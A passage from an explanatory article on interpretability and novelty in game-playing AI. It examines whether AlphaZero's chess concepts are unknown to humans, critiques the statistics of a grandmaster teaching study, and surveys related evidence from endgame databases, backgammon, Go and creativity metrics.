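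| Variety can come from bad play | Add games by a random player and by weaker versions of AlphaZero | The rank rises with playing strength |
| Openings and game length differ | Let AlphaZero continue from positions in grandmaster games, and compare the same move numbers | The gap remains |
| The score measures prominence | Measure the part of each concept outside the full human span | It is larger for discovered concepts than for familiar ones |
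| The vectors come from AlphaZero's games | Fit vectors for familiar concepts to rollouts from AlphaZero's games | Most of the familiar concepts fail |
| One network reads both sets | Repeat the rank comparison in a network that learned from grandmaster games | AlphaZero's games still have the higher rank |
| The rank misses combinations | Count how often pairs of familiar concepts occur together in each set | Some pairs are common in AlphaZero's games and missing from human ones |

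Schut and colleagues already had much of what the test on familiar concepts requires. In layer 19, their vectors for the presence of a piece satisfied 99% of the constraints on new positions, and their vectors for strategic themes satisfied 92%. The novelty score of a vector for "there is a queen on the board" would be informative, because that concept should never pass the novelty filter. They also used random vectors as a baseline for the teaching experiment and could run the same kind of vector through the filter.

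Researchers could adapt Jiralerspong and Bricken's use of artificial data into another control for chess by removing every position with one theme, such as a knight outpost, from the human sample. The novelty test should then flag the vector for outposts but not the vectors for themes still in the sample. Repeating this with both rare and common themes would show how often the test misses a real gap and how often it reports a false one.

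Researchers could compare AlphaZero with a network that learned from human games by adapting the check that Jiralerspong and Bricken use on real models. Jiralerspong and Bricken fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, use it to translate a feature, and amplify that feature in both models. A language model then rates how similarly the two models behave. Chess researchers could compare the networks' moves instead. A concept would be a stronger candidate for machine-only knowledge if amplifying it changed AlphaZero's choices in a consistent way and amplifying its translation did nothing similar in the other network.

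Only DeepMind can run these controls on AlphaZero, but other researchers could run nearly all of them on Leela Chess Zero, using existing databases of grandmaster games. Researchers could not use any of the controls to identify ideas that grandmasters know but do not play. They can do that only by giving the positions to grandmasters.

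## Could grandmasters find the machine's moves, and did teaching help?

Schut and colleagues tested whether people already knew the concepts found in AlphaZero by asking four grandmasters what they would play in a set of positions. They then showed the grandmasters AlphaZero's lines and tested them again on new positions.

In their preprint's acknowledgements, Schut and colleagues name the four grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four have held a world title of some kind, though Gukesh won his only in December 2024, after the preprint came out. The researchers wanted players at this level because people who already know nearly everything else should find it easiest to learn an idea just beyond human knowledge. But Kramnik had studied games between AlphaZero's checkpoints for McGrath and colleagues, so at least one of the four knew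 the program's style well when he first saw the puzzles.

### How the study worked

The study had three phases. In the first, the grandmasters had two hours to solve four puzzles for each of their concepts. In the second, they had one hour to study the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, they had two hours to solve four new puzzles for each concept. The researchers randomly assigned the puzzles to the first or third phase.

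Three grandmasters worked on three concepts each and the fourth on four, 13 in total, so most of them had about ten minutes to solve each puzzle and five minutes to study each solution. Schut and colleagues say that each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but this seems to count the studied puzzles twice. Each saw 24 to 32 different puzzles.

The researchers didn't tell the grandmasters what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. They also gave no explanations in words, because a generated description could be wrong. Leaving them out was probably wise, because when *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* tested eight large language models, their explanations of moves often relied on surface details instead of ideas that carry over to other positions. The grandmasters had to work out each idea from four examples and then recognise it in a mixed set of new puzzles.

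The grandmasters wrote down their reasoning along with their moves. An answer counted as correct if the move matched AlphaZero's, unless the reasoning was wrong. This reduces the credit for lucky guesses, but someone has to judge the reasoning, and the researchers admit that their own descriptions may not fully capture the concepts. They do not say in the published paper who the judges were, or whether the judges knew which phase an answer came from.

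Each puzzle was a prototype for one of the concepts. The researchers also applied four filters to the puzzles, but some weak ones passed. One, with the solution 65.Rd1, turned out to be uninformative.

### The scores

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
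| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved. The published table lists the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6%, which would be correct for a score of 7 out of 16 in the last phase. That phase had 15 puzzles, so the gain is about 9 percentage points.

The first grandmaster accounts for 5 of the 11 extra puzzles solved after teaching. Without that player, the total rises from 13 of 40 (33%) to 19 of 39 (49%). The four grandmasters' scores were also much closer together after teaching (42% to 58%) than before (0% to 38%), but they still missed more than half of the new puzzles.

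Scores went up on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and went down on two. Only one grandmaster studied each concept, because the researchers preferred to try many concepts and could not know in advance which ones people could learn. A concept's score could therefore have changed because of the concept, the player or the particular puzzles.

### How certain is the gain?

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. The standard error estimates how far the average might be from the value a much larger study would find. The average is correct, since 11 ÷ 13 = 0.85, but the standard error is too small to be consistent with the other published numbers.

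The researchers withheld individual answers to protect the players' privacy, so outsiders can't recalculate the standard error exactly, but the published counts do set a lower limit on it. The following calculation is not in the paper.

Two concepts lost at least one puzzle each. For the total to be +11, the eight concepts that improved must have gained at least 13 puzzles between them. The standard error is smallest when the changes are as even as possible, which means that five concepts gained two puzzles, three gained one and two lost one. The squared changes then add up to:

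5 × 2² + 3 × 1² + 2 × 1² = 25

The variance of the 13 changes is:

(25 − 11² ÷ 13) ÷ 12 = 1.31

The standard error is therefore at least:

√(1.31 ÷ 13) = 0.32

A standard error of 0.12 would require the squared changes to add up to about 12, but the squares of any whole-number changes that fit the published counts add up to at least 25.

The table shows how much this matters. The 95% interval is the average plus or minus 2.18 standard errors, the usual multiplier for 13 measurements.

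| Standard error | 95% interval for the average gain |
|---|---|
| 0.12 (published) | 0.58 to 1.11 |
| 0.32 (lowest possible) | 0.16 to 1.54 |

With a standard error of 0.32, the gain is still positive but could be very small. The true standard error could also be higher. The published counts allow for two concepts having gained three puzzles each and one having lost two, in which case the standard error would be 0.41 and the interval would include zero.

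The calculation also treats the 13 concepts as independent, although all the answers came from only four players. If teaching had no effect and each player was as likely to improve as to get worse, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that all four improved.

Schut and colleagues call the experiment a "preliminary human study" and a proof of concept in their abstract, and they say in the paper that statistical conclusions need a larger study. Later papers are not always as cautious. Lin and colleagues, for example, cite the work as having identified "machine-specific concepts transferable to humans" without mentioning the sample size.

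### Did the grandmasters lack the ideas?

That phrase contains two claims, which depend on different parts of the study. The first-phase scores are evidence about whether the concepts were specific to the machine. The rise in scores is evidence about whether people could learn them, but it would not show that the concepts were new, because players also improve with practice at familiar ones such as knight forks.

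The grandmasters missed 39 of the 52 puzzles before teaching. They called moves "something new" and "not natural", which suggests that they found them unfamiliar.

But the grandmasters also solved 13 puzzles without help, with reasoning that the researchers accepted. This means that for between four and ten of the 13 concepts, a grandmaster could already solve at least one puzzle. The upper limit is ten because the first grandmaster solved none of the puzzles for the other three concepts. The lower limit is four because the fourth grandmaster solved six puzzles, which must cover at least two concepts since each had only four puzzles, and the other two players add at least one concept each.

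The study measures each player against their own starting score, so these early successes do not inflate the gain. They are, however, partial evidence against the claim that the concepts were unknown. A grandmaster might find a move by calculation without knowing the general idea behind it, or might know the idea because players had learned it from machines. AlphaZero's games had been available for years by the time of the study, and top players prepare with similar engines.

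The missed puzzles are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, argues that grandmasters often know the concept and see that it applies, but reject the move because they overlook something later in the line. Its main example is a position that Schut and colleagues use to illustrate one of their concepts.

A grandmaster chose 9.Be3 in this position, a natural move that develops a bishop. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5, which encourages Black to attack the bishop with the pawn move 9...h6, and then retreats to e3. Black has gained a pawn move, but it weakens the squares around the king. Provoking a weakness like this is a standard technique, so the question is why it is worth doing here.

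The main justification for AlphaZero's 9.Bg5 comes several moves later. After 10...O-O 11.Nxd4 exd4 12.Qxd4 Ng4, Black's bishop attacks White's queen. White captures the knight with 13.hxg4, giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This sacrifice leaves White better if Black's pawn is on h6 but loses if the pawn is still on h7. A player who understands how to provoke weaknesses could still reject 9.Bg5 without noticing that the pawn's position would matter four moves later.

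The Lichess post also gives a more ordinary reason for 9.Bg5. In some lines Black wants to advance the f-pawn to f5, which is less effective once Black has a pawn on h6. A grandmaster could therefore choose AlphaZero's move for familiar reasons without seeing the queen sacrifice. It is unclear whether the scorers would have accepted that reasoning.

The grandmaster who worked on this concept improved from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4. This could mean that the player learned a new idea, or that AlphaZero's lines showed that a familiar idea works in more positions than expected. The grandmasters' notes might show which. If a player wrote that 9.Bg5 would provoke h6 and then rejected 9.Bg5, the player already had the idea but misjudged the position. However, the researchers have released only selected comments.

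### When AlphaZero's move is the wrong one to play

A grandmaster can also fully understand a position and still disagree with AlphaZero. In one puzzle, AlphaZero, playing Black in a drawn position, forces the draw at once with the pawn move 58...g4. A grandmaster called this "practically definitely a wrong move", meaning that it would be wrong in a real game against a person.

AlphaZero's training counts every draw as 0, whether the game ends now or 50 moves later. AlphaZero gains almost nothing by playing on in a drawn position against an opponent as strong as itself, but a human opponent may be tired or short of time. If Black could play on without risk and White would make a losing mistake one time in ten, playing on would be worth 0.55 points on average, compared with 0.5 for an immediate draw.

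A player who keeps the game going fails the puzzle by AlphaZero's standard, but that player may know that 58...g4 draws and may have a good reason to avoid it. Here the disagreement comes from the grandmaster's knowledge of how people behave when they play chess, which AlphaZero lacks.

Other evidence suggests that this difference matters in practice. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) finds that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for people, because an advantage may depend on playing a precise sequence of best moves. Jacobs's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* describes young grandmasters who deliberately choose slightly inferior lines that their opponents don't know. At the 2024 Candidates Tournament, Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu met the Ruy Lopez with a move that engines had long considered flawed and that the commentator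 Peter Leko said he had not seen in 25 years. Praggnanandhaa won the game, but a puzzle based on the position would have marked his move as a mistake.

The published results do not show how many of the 39 missed puzzles were like 58...g4. A fairer rule would accept any move that leads to the same result against best play. That would help in drawn positions, but not where a player prefers a small, safe advantage to a larger, riskier one.

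### Why might scores rise without any learning?

The puzzles in the last phase may have been easier. Chess sites can rate a puzzle's difficulty because so many people try it. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a year of Chess.com data covering 1.5 billion attempts at 441,113 puzzles rated from 100 to 4000, an average of more than 3,000 attempts each. In the AlphaZero study, only one grandmaster saw each puzzle, so nobody could measure its difficulty separately from that player's ability.

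The random split makes easier puzzles equally likely to land in either phase, but with four puzzles per phase, luck has a large effect on individual concepts. Suppose a grandmaster can solve four of a concept's eight puzzles and the teaching changes nothing. The grandmaster would still solve at least two more puzzles in the last phase than in the first 24% of the time, and at least two fewer just as often. The improvement by the grandmaster who went from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 is therefore weak evidence of learning that concept.

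Luck is a less plausible explanation for the whole result. The players solved 37 of the 103 puzzles in total. If they would have solved those 37 whatever they had been shown, a random split of the puzzles would put 24 or more of the 37 in the last phase only about 2% of the time.

Randomly allocating the puzzles does not control for changes in the players between phases. By the third phase, the grandmasters had practised the format for three hours and seen a dozen or more solutions, many of them quiet or surprising moves. A player who concluded that the obvious attacking move was usually wrong would score better on the new puzzles without understanding any of the concepts.

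Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which they call priming. They reply that top players routinely look for non-obvious ideas, and so are arguably harder to prime than weaker players. This is reasonable but only partly answers the objection, because grandmasters may always consider strange moves and still change how often they choose one. In the first phase, they couldn't know whether strange moves were more likely to be right in these positions than in ordinary ones, but they could after studying AlphaZero's solutions for an hour.

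Other factors could have lowered the scores, and the researchers list overthinking as one. Players also got no credit for mentioning AlphaZero's move in their notes if they then chose another, although they had at least noticed the right idea. An hour is also a short time to absorb three or four complex ideas, and the researchers suggest that players with unlimited time might learn more.

The study had no group that skipped the teaching and no puzzles on concepts that the players had not studied. Either would have helped separate learning from practice and priming. For example, one grandmaster could study AlphaZero's lines for three concepts and another for three different ones, and both could then take the test on all six. If each did better on the concepts they had studied, practice and priming could not explain the difference, since those should help equally with all six. This would have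 added 12 puzzles, or about two hours, to each player's final session. That is a lot to ask of world-class players, and the researchers say they limited the number of puzzles to avoid overburdening them.

A second control would use positions in which the natural move is correct. Players who had only learned to prefer odd moves would do worse on these positions after teaching, unlike players who had learned when AlphaZero's ideas apply.

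### Larger studies

Experiments outside chess have used the kind of control group that the grandmaster study lacked. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), people learn to solve a task over several generations. Each participant first works alone and then picks someone from the previous generation to learn from. Some groups can trace what they learn back to an AI that found a counterintuitive strategy, while others have only people to learn from. Everyone gets the same practice, so the first generation to learn from the AI can be compared directly with the first generation to learn only from people. Participants also write down their strategies, so the researchers can count how many can describe the counterintuitive one. A similar count in the chess study would show how many grandmasters could explain a concept after studying it.

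A much larger controlled experiment also tested how people learn chess from AI, although it involved club players and familiar ideas. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes a three-month study in which an AI tutor gave all students automatic tips, and some could also ask it for help at any time. Students who could ask for help improved by 30%, and the others by 64%. According to the experiment's *Research platform overview*, more than 200 chess-club students took part, and the help on demand revealed solutions.

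This gives some support to Schut and colleagues' teaching method, since the grandmasters had to attempt every puzzle before seeing AlphaZero's answer. It does not show whether the answers contained new ideas.

In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025), DeepMind later asked chess experts to judge puzzles made by a system meant to produce surprising, counterintuitive and visually pleasing positions. TarjeiJS reports in *DeepMind's AI Learns To Create Original Chess Puzzles, Praised By GMs* that some of the puzzles impressed experts in chess composition. An expert can find a puzzle surprising without learning anything that helps with the next one, so these judgements cannot replace a test on unseen positions.

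No larger study seems to have repeated the teaching experiment with grandmasters. Repeating it would not require access to AlphaZero, because the puzzles are already public. Another team could give the same puzzles to several dozen strong players, with half studying AlphaZero's lines and the other half studying lines from unrelated positions. With many players on each puzzle, the team could also measure its difficulty and see which of the 13 concepts strong players consistently miss. The team would have to exclude players who had already seen the published solutions.

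## Can novelty be judged from the moves alone?

Researchers can also test for novelty without looking inside a network. They need to show that a machine's move is good and that people would not have chosen it. Usually they rely on an engine's evaluation of the move, which may be wrong. But in endings with only a few pieces, a computer can work out the correct result of every position, so researchers only have to find out what people believed.

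### Endings that computers have solved

An endgame database, or tablebase, lists the result of every position with a given set of pieces. The program that builds it works backwards from every checkmate. It finds the positions where the side to move can give checkmate, then those where every legal move lets the opponent do so, and repeats these two steps until it finds no new positions. The remaining positions are draws. Five pieces can stand on the board in 64 × 63 × 62 × 61 × 60 ways, or about 915 million. Without pawns, most of these are rotations or mirror images of others, and removing the duplicates leaves about 114 million, which was manageable even for computers of the 1980s.

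*Rook versus Bishop* (Müller and Haworth, 2013) describes how these databases changed chess theory. In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson built one for two bishops against a knight. Chess theorists had believed that the side with the knight could draw by reaching a defensive setup called the Kling-Horwitz position, but the database proved that the bishops generally win. The proof does not account for the rule that lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so some of these wins may not be possible in a real game.

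Other verdicts were overturned later. Theorists had assumed that a queen with a g-pawn and an h-pawn beats a lone queen, but the game is usually a draw if the defending king is well placed. In an ending from 1989 with a rook against a bishop, players believed that the bishop's side had an unbreakable defence, and Müller had repeatedly said so in print. But White can win by exchanging a pair of pawns at the right moment, although checkmate then takes another 73 moves even with perfect play. Müller and Haworth add that such reversals are very rare for major positions. In another of their examples, from a 2011 game, computer analysis confirmed that the defence holds.

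In these cases, players had published the old verdicts in books, so no stand-in for human knowledge is needed. A proof that contradicts a published verdict is clearly something people did not know. But the proof depends on the software being right, and the first database for a six-piece ending contained a few errors. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, say that the only known way to check a database is to build another from scratch. When they moved their systems to a new computer, they spent five months tracking down discrepancies.

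A list of a hundred million results also isn't a concept. A player who memorised the new verdict on two bishops against a knight would know that the bishops win but not how. Michie and Hayes-Michie report that John Roycroft, whom they call the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied this ending in the mid-1980s and then took a test on it. He mastered at least part of the ending but could not master all of it.

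The researchers then chose an ending they considered even harder, two bishops against a queen. They sent 13 grandmasters one of the longest winning lines in the database and asked them to divide it into phases of play. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers not to make their comments public. If the best players cannot divide a line into phases, they probably have no concepts that explain it, but the line may not contain any concepts. A perfect move can be correct because of many particular variations, with no general idea connecting it to the next move.

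### Michie's criterion

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, wanted programs that could teach people their discoveries. In 1988 he proposed a standard, which *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) summarises as three levels. A weak learner improves with more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols that people can read. An ultra-strong learner also helps people do better on new problems than people who study the examples on their own.

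Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) tested this with a simple game in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*. Two players take turns claiming cells, and a player wins by holding three cells on the same island or three with the same resource. The game is equivalent to noughts and crosses but looks different. A program worked out winning rules, and the researchers turned them into text and pictures. One rule for winning in two moves is to create two lines that each need only one more mark while the opponent has no such line.

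People given short rules that were easy to apply did better on new positions than people who taught themselves. When the rules were too complicated or took too many steps to apply, people did worse than those with no help. Ai and colleagues also mention earlier programs that learned to classify chess endings correctly but produced decision trees too complex for chess experts to follow.

The 2025 study applied the standard to finding faults in electrical circuits. It compared people who taught themselves with people given explanations generated with a language model and people given short explanations written by experts. The language model's explanations were not yet good enough to teach the strategy. The teaching experiment with four grandmasters resembles these studies but had no self-taught group, so it does not fully meet Michie's criterion.

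The criterion also does not measure novelty. The noughts-and-crosses strategy meets the criterion, although people have known it for generations. The verdict on two bishops against a knight was new to everyone, yet the leading expert learned only part of how to play the ending. A claim that knowledge is both new and learnable therefore needs evidence of both.

### TD-Gammon and the opening rolls

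Backgammon has more than 10²⁰ positions, too many for a complete database, and the dice make it impractical to search many moves ahead. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a program that learned to judge positions by playing against itself. After each turn, it adjusted its previous estimate of the result towards its new one.

A version that received only the positions of the checkers (the pieces) reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. The stronger versions also received features that encoded concepts from human experts, so TD-Gammon, unlike AlphaZero, did not learn entirely without human knowledge. They played a series of games against leading players:

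| Version | Games | Net result in points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

TD-Gammon was therefore slightly behind the best players or level with them. It still chose different moves from theirs in some positions, and the former world champion Bill Robertie thought it had found "some genuinely novel strategies" that improved on how top players usually played. A program can find a good strategy that people have missed without being stronger than they are.

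The best-known example is an opening move in backgammon. Players number the board's 24 points and move their checkers from high numbers to low ones. With an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1, the standard way to play the 1 was to move a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point. This move, called slotting, leaves a single checker where the opponent can hit it, but if the checker survives, the player can build a strong position. TD-Gammon rated the safer move from 24 to 23 higher. Tournament players tried it with success, and within a few years slotting had disappeared from tournaments.

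*Snowie 4*, an early review of a later backgammon program, reports that earlier programs had never favoured slotting with a 2-1, however many games they simulated, but that the new program favoured it in almost every situation. By 2006 some tournament players were slotting with a 2-1 again.

The players of the 1990s did learn a judgement from the machine that was new to them. For the 2-1 roll, that judgement may have been wrong, or the two moves may be so close that small changes in a program change which one it ranks higher. Experts adopt a machine's move because they find it convincing, but they can be mistaken about it, just as they were about the old move. Tesauro notes that backgammon players had already abandoned many strongly held beliefs over the previous 20 years, so human knowledge was changing before TD-Gammon.

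### How unlikely was move 37?

DeepMind's AlphaGo played move 37 in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Google DeepMind (2026) says that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but that about 100 moves later the stone was in exactly the right place to win the game. Google's 2016 account put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui, a professional player quoted by Google Arts & Culture, said AlphaGo calculated this number itself.

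AlphaGo could produce such a number because, unlike AlphaZero, it began by learning from a large database of human games. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo* explains that one of its networks learned to predict the likely next move. A network of this kind gives every legal move *a* a score *s*ₐ and turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*(*a*) = exp(*s*ₐ) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + …)

The sum covers all the legal moves. If there are three, with scores of 5, 3 and −4, their probabilities are 88%, 12% and about 1 in 9,200. Training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the move the human player chose. A move gets a tiny probability if people rarely played anything like it in similar positions, even if the network has never seen the same position before.

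The estimate for move 37 is very low even for Go. With 36 stones on the board, 325 points were empty, so a player choosing at random would have had a 1 in 325 chance of picking it. The network rated it about 30 times less likely than that. But most of the empty points would have been bad places to play, and the network presumably gave many of them tiny probabilities too, so a low estimate doesn't set move 37 apart from bad moves.

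Games also often include a very unlikely move. If 300 of the legal moves at each turn have a probability of 1 in 100,000 each, a player has a 0.3% chance of playing one of them on any given turn and a 26% chance of playing at least one over 100 moves. Move 37's low probability is more impressive because the commentators noticed that the move was extraordinary before they knew its probability.

The best evidence that people can find low-probability moves is Lee Sedol's move 78, which won him the fourth game. Google gives it the same probability, 1 in 10,000. The estimate describes what people usually play, and a top player can find something unusual. A move can therefore be both unlikely and excellent without showing machine-only knowledge.

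A single estimate like this is hard to check because the position came up once, and one person's choice gives almost no evidence about odds of 1 in 10,000. Researchers can instead check the model by pooling many positions. If the model is accurate, people should have played about 100 of every million legal moves it rated at 1 in 10,000. If they played 300, the model underestimates unusual moves, and its probability for move 37 may also be too low.

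### Probabilities by rating

How likely a human is to play a move depends on the player. The original Maia therefore consisted of nine networks, each trained on games by players in a different rating band, from 1100 to 1900. Maia-2 replaces them with a single network that has a rating setting, so researchers can see how the probability of a move in a given position changes with the player's strength.

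The table shows three invented moves, all of which a strong engine considers best.

| Move | Player rated 1100 | Player rated 1500 | Player rated 2000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 2% | 15% |
| B | 8% | 2% | 0.1% |
| C | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Players learn Move A as they improve, so most grandmasters would probably know it. Move C is the natural candidate for a new idea, since even the strongest players in the model almost never choose it. Beginners play Move B, perhaps by accident, but better players have learned not to. If the engine is right, experienced players follow a rule that fails in this position. A test that looked only for moves that are unlikely at every rating would miss Move B.

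An improbable move can also have nothing to do with knowledge, most simply because it's a mistake. Researchers should therefore check the move with a different engine or a much longer search. Using the program's own evaluation would be circular, because the program probably wouldn't have played a move it rated as bad.

A program can also choose a good but unusual move by chance. If five moves are equally strong, it may happen to choose the one people play least. Researchers can check for this by comparing the machine's move with the one people play most often. If both lead to the same result, the machine's choice is not evidence of knowledge that people lack.

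The third possibility is that a player knows the idea but, in calculating the line, misses a later detail, as with 9.Bg5. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* measures how demanding a line is, using the gap Δ between the engine's scores for the best and second-best moves, in hundredths of a pawn. In its model, a player finds the best move with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/Δ₀)), where Δ₀ is about 100 for a beginner and 10 for an expert. The measure is the line's entropy, which is the sum of −log₂ of these probabilities over its half-moves.

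For a line of eight half-moves with the same gap each time, the entropy is:

| Gap at each half-move | Beginner | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (a tenth of a pawn) | 7.4 bits | 3.6 bits |
| 100 (one pawn) | 3.6 bits | less than 0.001 bits |

The paper treats 4 bits as a manageable load for a person. In 100 games from the 2023 World Rapid Championship, experts were most likely to face lines above 4 bits when the position was roughly equal. About 64% of positions were within a pawn of equality.

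If a machine's move is improbable but the line after it has low entropy, it is less likely that people miss the move because of the calculation, and more plausible that they lack an idea. But the measure assumes that a move is easy to see when it is much better than the alternatives. A quiet retreat or a queen sacrifice may be the only winning move, several pawns better than any other, and still be very hard to find. The formula would count it as adding almost no difficulty. Replacing the assumed probabilities with Maia's predictions for each move would fix this, because Maia learned from the moves people actually found.

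### Looking for the first time somebody played a move

A simpler approach is to search old games. If nobody played a move before the machine did, it may be new. Yang and Tuzhilin (2026), in *Towards Defining, Measuring and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications*, use such a test as part of a formula for how creative a chess move is:

*C* = *N*^α × *V*^β × *S*^γ

*N* stands for newness, *V* for value and *S* for surprise, and the exponents set how much each one matters. Because the formula multiplies the three, a move that scores zero on any one of them scores zero overall.

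Yang and Tuzhilin used 94,565 games, with 7.7 million moves, from a ChessBase collection that covers 1610 to 2024. The 10,842 games from before 1960 form the starting stock of known moves. They then add later games year by year, so they compare a move from 2021, for example, with everything played up to the end of 2020. Newness is 1 if the move has never occurred before and 0 otherwise. Value is the score from Stockfish. To measure surprise, they represent moves numerically and calculate how far the new move is from the average of the moves that earlier players chose in the same position.

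Yang and Tuzhilin tested the formula using comments by expert annotators. Three language models picked out the comments that were about creativity, which left 639 moves, 78% of them labelled creative. The better version of the formula had an AUC of 0.636, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen creative move above a randomly chosen uncreative one. Guessing would give 0.5. Yang and Tuzhilin consider this satisfactory for such a difficult task, partly because a network for a medical prediction task had scored 0.60. That comparison is weak evidence about chess, and the estimate is uncertain because only about 140 moves were labelled uncreative. The simpler version scored 0.618, with a standard deviation of 0.08 across five test groups.

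A first-occurrence test works best in the opening, where many games pass through the same positions. Later in the game, most positions have never occurred before. If a move counts as the same only when the position is the same, every move in a new position counts as new, including an obvious recapture. The surprise measure doesn't help either, because it needs earlier games from the same position. Matching a broader pattern, such as a queen returning to the first rank during an attack, would avoid this problem, but somebody would have to define the pattern in advance.

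A move's absence from a database is also weak evidence that people wouldn't play it, unless the position is very common. Suppose one strong player in 100 would choose a certain move. If a database contains 50 games with that position, there is a 61% chance that nobody in it played the move. To be 95% confident that people play a move less than once in 10,000 times, researchers would need about 30,000 games from the same position in which nobody played it. Only well-known opening positions come up that often. A model like Maia is useful because it can estimate probabilities for positions with no history, although the estimates are only as good as the model.

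Yang and Tuzhilin also draw on the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between ideas that are new in history and ideas that are new only to the person who has them. Their formula can measure either kind of novelty, depending on whether the stock contains everybody's games or one player's. A claim that a concept lies outside human knowledge requires the first kind. If a single grandmaster fails to find AlphaZero's move, that is evidence only that the move is new to that grandmaster.

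Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to Go in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*. They identified moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021 that had not appeared in earlier games, and used a strong Go program to estimate how much each human move changed the chance of winning compared with the program's choice. Novel moves became more common and better after superhuman programs arrived. Checking quality separates useful new moves from mere oddities, but the study covers human moves, which players may have copied from a program or found while experimenting more freely.

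### When players copy the machine

If people start to play a move only after a machine shows it to them, they probably did not know how good it was before. The change in backgammon openings is evidence of this kind. A possible example in chess is what *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* calls AlphaZero's "march of the rook's pawn". When the opponent has castled on the kingside, AlphaZero often pushes its h-pawn to h6, where it restricts the opponent's king.

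Researchers could test this by counting how often grandmasters advanced the pawn this way before and after AlphaZero's games became public. If the rate rose to 6 in 100 games after decades at 2, that would suggest players learned something from the machine, but the earlier games would show that they already knew the plan and had undervalued it. A rate of zero beforehand would be stronger evidence of a new idea. Even then, it would be difficult to credit AlphaZero alone, because Leela Chess Zero became available soon afterwards.

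The same process makes later human games unsuitable as a baseline. Jacobs reports that masters often play the first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following lines they have checked with an engine. Draws have become more common among top players, and all 12 classical games of the 2018 world championship match were drawn. Evenly matched players would draw often anyway, but grandmaster games from the 2020s contain many moves that the players prepared with an engine.

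Games like these make it harder to find knowledge that only machines have. A model trained on them will score machine-taught moves as normal, and activations collected from them will already include some of the machine's ideas. A concept that still looks new against such a baseline is more likely to be new now, but one that doesn't may have been new in 2017 and become common knowledge since.

Using only older games solves that problem but creates another. Players may have later discovered a move missing from human games in 1990 without AlphaZero's help. The best cut-off is therefore just before AlphaZero's games became public, although by 2017 players had already been learning from earlier engines for years. Researchers could also compare several cut-offs, which Matilda's year setting makes easier for Go.

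Grandmasters now choose offbeat lines to surprise their opponents, which also complicates first-occurrence tests. Such a line could first appear in the database under a human player's name even though the player found it with an engine.

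## What have tests in Go and other games found?

Researchers have also looked for machine ideas in Go, shogi and draughts (checkers). For Go, anyone can download KataGo, an open-source program that has beaten top human players. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point next to it.

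### Probing with the players' own words

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) applied linear probes to Go-playing networks in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*. They collected 458,182 comments from 9,524 full-size games that volunteers had reviewed for weaker players. For each of 30 common Go terms, they trained probes to predict from a network's activations whether the reviewer's comment on a position used the term. One of their two networks had learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games, and the other, ELF OpenGo, had learned by playing itself.

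The probes did best on "pincer", an attack on a stone approaching a corner, with an AUC of 0.91 for both networks, where guessing gives 0.5. They did worse on vaguer words such as "cut", with AUCs of 0.64 and 0.65. Across words, the two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97, so the self-taught network contained much the same human vocabulary as the imitator. Like the chess probes, these can't find an idea that players have no word for.

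### How much does each group of stones contribute?

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, did not need a vocabulary. They studied KataGo's value network, which estimates White's probability *p* of winning from a position, and converted the estimate into a score:

*v* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The score is 0 at 50% and positive when White is ahead. The researchers remove stones in every combination and work out which part of the score belongs to each group. Suppose White has two stones, A and B, and the rest of the board stays the same. These numbers are invented:

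| Stones present | White's winning chance | Score *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | −0.2 |
| A only | 55% | 0.2 |
| B only | 57% | 0.3 |
| Both | 82% | 1.5 |

Adding A to the empty case raises the score by 0.4, and adding B raises it by 0.5. If the stones worked independently, both together would give −0.2 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.7. The actual score is 1.5, so the remaining 0.8 belongs to the pair. The general formula for a set of stones *S* is:

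*I*(*S*) = sum over every subset *T* of *S* of (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) × *v*(*T*)

Here |*S*| is the number of stones in *S*. For the pair, this gives 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 + (−0.2) = 0.8.

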